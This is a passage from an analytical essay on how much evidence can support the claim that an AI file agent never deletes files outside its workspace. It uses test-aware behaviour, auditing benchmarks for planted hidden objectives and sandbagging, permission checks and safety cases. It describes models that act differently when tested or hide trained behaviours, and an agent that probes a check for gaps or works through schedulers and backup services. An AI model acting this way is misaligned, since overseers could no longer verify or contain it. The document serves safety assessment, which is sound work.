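The first row uses Anthropic's 26% and assumes that the model took every other problem for real work. On that assumption, a test-dependent agent would still miss too many tests to avoid detection for long. But the developer can't rely on this, because recognition may improve, as it did during OpenAI's training run. The agent could also follow a more cautious rule and delete a file only when it has positive evidence that the context is real. It could then pass every test while failing to recognise most of them, because the tests would lack that evidence.

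### Whether such rivals deserve a low prior

If the tests can't separate the two hypotheses, the developer has to argue about their prior probabilities. The obvious argument is that the test-dependent rule is more complicated, because it consists of "never delete an outside file" plus an exception. Under a prior based on program length, each bit needed to describe the exception halves the test-dependent rule's prior probability.

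Goodman replied that simplicity depends on which terms we start with. Suppose we call a thing bleen if somebody examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue if somebody examines it before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so to them green would be the more complicated colour. Goodman thought that we should prefer terms that people have long used to make successful predictions, which include "green" but not "grue".

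For a neural network, the choice of starting terms is partly an empirical matter. If a model has to work out from its context whether it is in a test, describing the exception may well take 20 bits. If it already represents this fact for some other purpose, the exception may take only three bits. The developer's claim is then only eight times as probable as the rival, and testing could never raise the claim's probability above 8/9, or 89%. Anthropic's measurements suggest that some models do have such a representation, but they don't show that deleting files or any other dangerous behavior depends on it.

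Learning theory has a theorem in favour of simple hypotheses, but it doesn't help here. At most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of exactly k bits. One that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases fits n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, so the chance that any of these bad hypotheses fits is at most

2^k (1 − ε)^n.

For k = 20, ε = 0.001 and n = 30,000, this is about one in ten million. A 20-bit hypothesis that fits 30,000 examples is therefore very probably right in at least 99.9% of new cases, if they come from the same source as the examples. If the examples are all tests, the theorem applies only to further tests, and both of our hypotheses get all of those right. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* notes that results of this type hold in restricted settings, and that philosophers still disagree over whether preferring simplicity leads us towards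 the truth or is merely practical.

The other argument for a low prior is that training doesn't pick policies at random by volume. People who fear test-dependent behaviour sometimes reason by counting, since far more policies behave well in training and badly elsewhere than behave well everywhere. Yao makes an extreme claim of this sort, that the safe policies have zero volume in the space of all policies. But far more functions also fit a set of training photographs and fail on new ones than succeed on both, and trained image classifiers still usually do well on new photographs. Volume is also a poor guide to the safety of a whole system. If the operating system blocks every outside deletion, the file agent satisfies the claim whatever the model's weights are.

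Networks generalise well on the whole, which is some evidence against arbitrary exceptions, such as one for use 738,291. It is weaker evidence against an exception for tests, because tests are a real category that training data contains a great deal about. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models further on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, without having been shown examples of behaving differently in a test.

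Santos-Grueiro argues that the three-billion-parameter model also counters the simplicity objection, since ordinary training methods were enough to produce a test-dependent policy. This only shows that a network can learn such a rule when its training examples require it. A developer wants to know how often networks learn the rule when nobody trains them to, and no good estimate exists yet.

The answer probably depends on how the developer trained the agent. Suppose that an early version sometimes emptied a neighbouring folder to free up disk space, and that the developer penalised it whenever this happened in a test. Following the rule "never empty other folders" would have earned the same rewards as following "never empty other folders in a test", so the training gave the agent no reason to learn the first instead of the second. Emptying the folder also frees up disk space, whereas an arbitrary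 exception to the rule would serve no purpose. A developer who found and penalised deletions in easily recognisable tests should therefore give the test-dependent hypothesis a higher prior than a developer whose agent never attempted to delete anything outside its own folder.

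## Evidence that can raise the probability of a universal claim

A developer learns nothing from a million passed tests if an agent with a hidden fault would have passed them too. Evidence for the claim "the agent never deletes an outside file" must be much less likely to appear if some context leads to a deletion than if none does. Suppose the developer searches for a failure, for example by studying the model's weights or its training data, and finds none. The more likely the search was to find a failure if one existed, the more this result supports the claim.

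### Detection probability

That chance is the detection probability, s. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) defined it for ordinary software and called it testability, the probability that a test rejects a program, given that the program is faulty. It depends on how the tester picks inputs and on the oracle, the person or program that judges each result.

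If the agent has no failure, a search without false alarms is certain to find nothing. If the agent has one, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − s. The Bayes factor for "no failure" is therefore

1/(1 − s).

With s = 0.9, a clean search multiplies the odds by ten. A prior of 0.01 is odds of 1:99, which become 10:99, so the probability rises to 10/109, or about 0.09.

| Detection probability s | Factor | A prior of 0.01 becomes | A prior of 0.5 becomes |
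|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

A clean search result can raise the claim's probability from 1% to 99% only if the search misses at most about one failure in 9,800. If the search also reports failures in a fraction *a* of faultless systems, a clean result multiplies the odds by only (1 − *a*)/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability that the search finds a failure when there is one.

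The probability that the system is faultless depends on its prior probability as well as on s, though s is easily mistaken for it. Bertolino and Strigini imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect, and a series of tests that catches 95% of the faulty ones. All 200 perfect programs pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes is therefore perfect with probability 200/690, or 0.29, although a statistician could report 95% confidence in it. They add that passing a few tests would give a program the same confidence level whether notorious incompetents or the best company in the field wrote it.

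A second search helps only if it can find failures the first one missed. If two searches each find 90% of failures and their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of failures. Finding nothing in either search then multiplies the odds that the system never fails by 100. If both miss the same 10%, the second search adds nothing.

### Why s is hard to know

The developer can't measure s on the agent itself. If the agent has no failure, s describes failures it might have had. Bertolino and Strigini remark that nobody can measure testability with certainty until the faults are found, and by then it no longer matters. Debugging also tends to lower s, because testers first remove the faults that are easiest to find.

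A common way to estimate s is to plant faults and count how many the search finds. Bertolino and Strigini consider this reasonable for small procedures, where an artificial slip in a line or two probably resembles a real one. They call it untrustworthy for complex software, where many failures come from subtle faults such as mismatches between modules, and where two faults can partly hide each other. They concluded that nobody had a trustworthy way to measure testability for programs that need extremely high reliability.

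Planted faults can mislead a developer even if the search finds all of them. Suppose that, if the agent has a failure, there is a 20% chance that it is of a kind the search can't find. Then s is at most 0.8, and a clean search multiplies the odds that the agent has no failure by at most five. Planting more faults of the findable kind would only give a more precise estimate of how often the search finds faults of that kind.

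Bertolino and Strigini recommend raising s by watching a program's internal state as well as its output, so that the tester can notice errors that do no visible harm. They warn against raising it by making faulty programs fail more often, because any fault that testing still misses is then more dangerous. The developer of the file agent could record every command the model issues, including those that the operating system blocks. A blocked deletion would then reveal the model's fault without the loss of a file. Inspecting the model's internals might reveal more, because the inspector could find the cause of a failure without finding a context that triggers it.

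### Searches for planted behaviour

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (earning a high score in training by unintended means). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model without being told the objective, and three of them found it.

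Three successes out of four suggest that s is about 0.75, which would multiply the odds by four. But with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from 19% to 99%, so the factor could be from 1.2 to about 160. All four teams also studied the same model, so the exercise shows how easy one planted objective was to find, and the next might be much harder.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the task to AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found the objective in 13% of its runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Just four independent runs at 13% would have a 43% chance of at least one success,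 so the parallel runs probably shared many of their mistakes, or the pooling discarded some correct answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark, with 56 models. Each was a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and ended with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A separate language model, given the right answer, judged whether any guess matched.

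The last column below shows how much a clean search would multiply the odds if the success rate were the detection probability:

| Search | Target | Success rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | one model with a hidden objective | 3 of 4 | 4 |
| One AI agent | the same model | 13% | 1.1 |
| Many AI agents, findings pooled | the same model | 42% | 1.7 |
| *AuditBench* agent, chat only | all 56 models | 35.5% | 1.6 |
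| The same with the best tool | all 56 models | 58.0% | 2.4 |
| The same with the best tool | trained on documents, weaker training against confession | 86.6% | 7.5 |
| The same, average over tools | trained on conversations, stronger training against confession | 22.2% | 1.3 |

Even the factor of 7.5 would raise a prior of 1% only to about 7%.

The best tool gave the model many fragments of raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points on average.

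Some tools helped a lot in particular cases. One behaviour was a bias against regulating AI, which appeared when users discussed specific legislation. In one version of the model, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can label. The autoencoder helped because some of its features concerned AI governance.

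Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped, but the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, in which it kept inventing users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This is encouraging for a developer who worries about a deletion that depends on who is asking, because a model that learned the condition from its training text might reproduce it when writing similar text.

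### From planted faults to natural ones

The success rates in *AuditBench* are not quite detection probabilities, because the agent always makes ten guesses and never declares a model clean. A developer who doesn't know the answer would have to test every guess, and could call the search clean only if all ten were wrong. Agents also missed evidence available to them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find the cheating.

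The larger doubt is whether natural faults resemble planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour added by brief extra training may be easier to find than one that emerges diffusely. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's weights before and after such training and isolates the planted behaviour along the dominant direction of change. A fault that developed over the whole of training may have no such direction and so be harder to find. Comparing two versions of a model also can't reveal a fault that both have.

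Planted faults also differ in how often auditors find them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with a planted bias in clinical questions. Auditors recovered biases about race most often, then gender, then age. The paper also measured how often each model's written reasoning openly used the bias when it gave a biased answer. This rate correlated strongly (0.79) with the success of audits that relied on the model's outputs alone. So the measured s was lowest for faults that a model acts on without mentioning, which are the faults a developer has most reason to worry about.

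Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to a model's outputs alone wasn't enough to identify deliberately underperforming models in a 2025 exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses similar exercises to evaluate interpretability tools, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

The file agent's developer has an easier task than these auditors in one way, because the developer already knows which behaviour to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. But the planted behaviours showed up regularly in suitable situations, whereas a single failure in one strange context is enough to make the universal claim false. I don't see how any current audit could be likely to detect a failure that occurs in one context out of 10^5,000,000.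 A clean audit can support the claim that the model has no general tendency to delete outside files. To make the universal claim probable, the developer needs to base it on something much simpler than the model.

### Moving the claim to a simpler part

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, A and B. Channel A is complicated and presumably has faults. Channel B is simple enough, and has been analysed thoroughly enough, that it may be perfect. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state, so the system fails only if both fail.

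P(A and B both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

The right-hand side equals P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) only if A's failure in a random use is independent of whether B is imperfect, so the developer's doubts about the two components must be unrelated. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider an assessor who is uncertain about both figures in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*.

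Multiplying the model's attempt rate by the chance that the check is imperfect can understate the risk when one mistake affects both. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer misunderstood symbolic links, the entries that redirect from one folder to another. If so, the check has a gap, and the model, trained on the developer's examples, attempts an outside deletion through a link in 5% of uses. Otherwise, the check is perfect and the model attempts an outside deletion in about one use in 2,000. The average attempt rate is still about 0.001 and the chance of an imperfect check is still 0.01, so their product is about 0.00001. But the probability that a random use ends in an outside deletion can be as high as 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, which is about 50 times the product.

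### An agent that looks for the gap

A capable agent can break the independence by itself. When the check refuses a command, the agent reads the error message and may try another route to finish its job. If the check has no gap, every route fails. If it has one, the agent may find it and keep using it. The model's attempts then depend on the state of the check, and the bound becomes 0.01 multiplied by the chance of an attempt when the check is imperfect:

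| Chance of an attempt per use, if the check is imperfect | Bound on outside deletions per use |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent of the check) | 0.00001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 1 (the agent always finds the gap) | 0.01 |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly concludes from the July attack on Hugging Face that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of containment, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

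Having AI models attack the containment is also a search with some probability of detecting a flaw. It is more realistic than a search that relies on artificial faults, because the attackers resemble the systems that the containment has to hold. However, a clean result is weak evidence if the models don't attack as well as they can.

All this affects the universal claim less than it affects the failure rate. If the check is perfect with probability 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that no outside deletion ever gets past it, whether or not the model's attempts depend on the check. This holds only if "perfect" means that the check withstands anything a determined agent might try, including attempts to change the check itself.

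### What the permission check has to cover

The developer can run the agent under an account that has no permission to change anything outside the workspace. An operating system offers a limited number of operations that delete, empty, move or overwrite a file, so the developer can prove that each one fails when this account uses it on a file outside the workspace.

The agent must also be unable to act through anyone else's permissions. It could leave a script in the workspace that the user's scheduler later runs with the user's permissions. It could ask a backup service with wider permissions to "restore" an empty version of the thesis. The developer therefore has to forbid other programs from running files in the workspace, and either deny the agent access to services with wider permissions or put the same check inside them. These restrictions make the agent less useful. For example, before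 it can clear out a downloads folder, somebody has to add that folder to the workspace.

Planted faults are more informative for the check than for the model, since Bertolino and Strigini accept them as plausible stand-ins for real faults in small procedures. Suppose the developer makes 200 copies of the check, each with one planted fault, and a fixed set of tests exposes all 200. With 95% confidence, s is at least 98.5%. If the real check passes the same tests, taking s as 98.5% multiplies the odds of perfection by 67, which raises a prior of 90% to about 99.8%. This result still depends on the planted faults resembling real ones. They might not, because a misunderstanding about symbolic links would probably affect both the check and the choice of faults to plant.

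Once the check is in place, further audits of the model add little to the probability of the universal claim. Suppose the check is perfect with probability 0.99, and the model has a 1% chance of never attempting an outside deletion, whether or not the check is perfect. The probability that no outside deletion occurs is then at least 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.9901. An audit with s = 0.9 that finds nothing raises the 1% to about 9%, but raises the lower bound only to 0.9909. Raising the probability that the check is perfect from 0.99 to 0.998 would remove four-fifths of the remaining doubt. Audits are still worth doing for harms that no permission check can block, such as bad advice about which files are safe to delete.

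### Safety cases

Regulated industries usually combine evidence of this kind in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The argument divides a main claim into smaller ones until each has evidence that a reviewer can examine. For the file agent, part of it might look like this:

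| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks every outside deletion | a proof, and tests that find planted faults | a route the specification leaves out |
| The model rarely attempts one | tests drawn from actual use, and audits | the model may recognise the tests |
| Users can recover a lost file | backups, and practice in restoring them | a deletion that nobody notices for months |

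The third claim doesn't raise the probability that the failure never happens, because restoring a file doesn't undo the failure. It belongs in the safety case because a safety case is about risk, which depends on how much harm a failure does as well as on how likely it is.

By 2026, developers had only begun to apply this method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. A case study by Feakins and colleagues builds on other researchers' theoretical sketches. It covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

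OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further towards practice. It proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

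The guidelines combine several kinds of evidence discussed here. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends measuring whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and attacking its sandboxes with models taken from the training run. It also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a safety case that followed them would not cover customers' use of the file agent.

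IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, each with a veto. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of missing the problem in a flawed safety case, and their misses are independent, all three miss it one time in eight. Their approval multiplies the odds that the case is sound by eight, assuming they never reject a sound one. If all three rely on the same summary by the research team, the factor may be closer to two. OpenAI also wants the managers in charge of a training run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to read it carefully.

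None of these documents claims that an AI system never fails. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats a system as safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical future model. The sketches describe a mathematical guarantee as probably infeasible and ideally aim to bound the probability of catastrophe.

A safety case can still contain a universal claim about one part of a system. If the developer of the file agent can defend a 99.8% probability that the check is perfect, the developer can put the risk of the check ever letting an outside deletion through at 0.2% or less, however many times it is used, as long as the check and its surroundings don't change.
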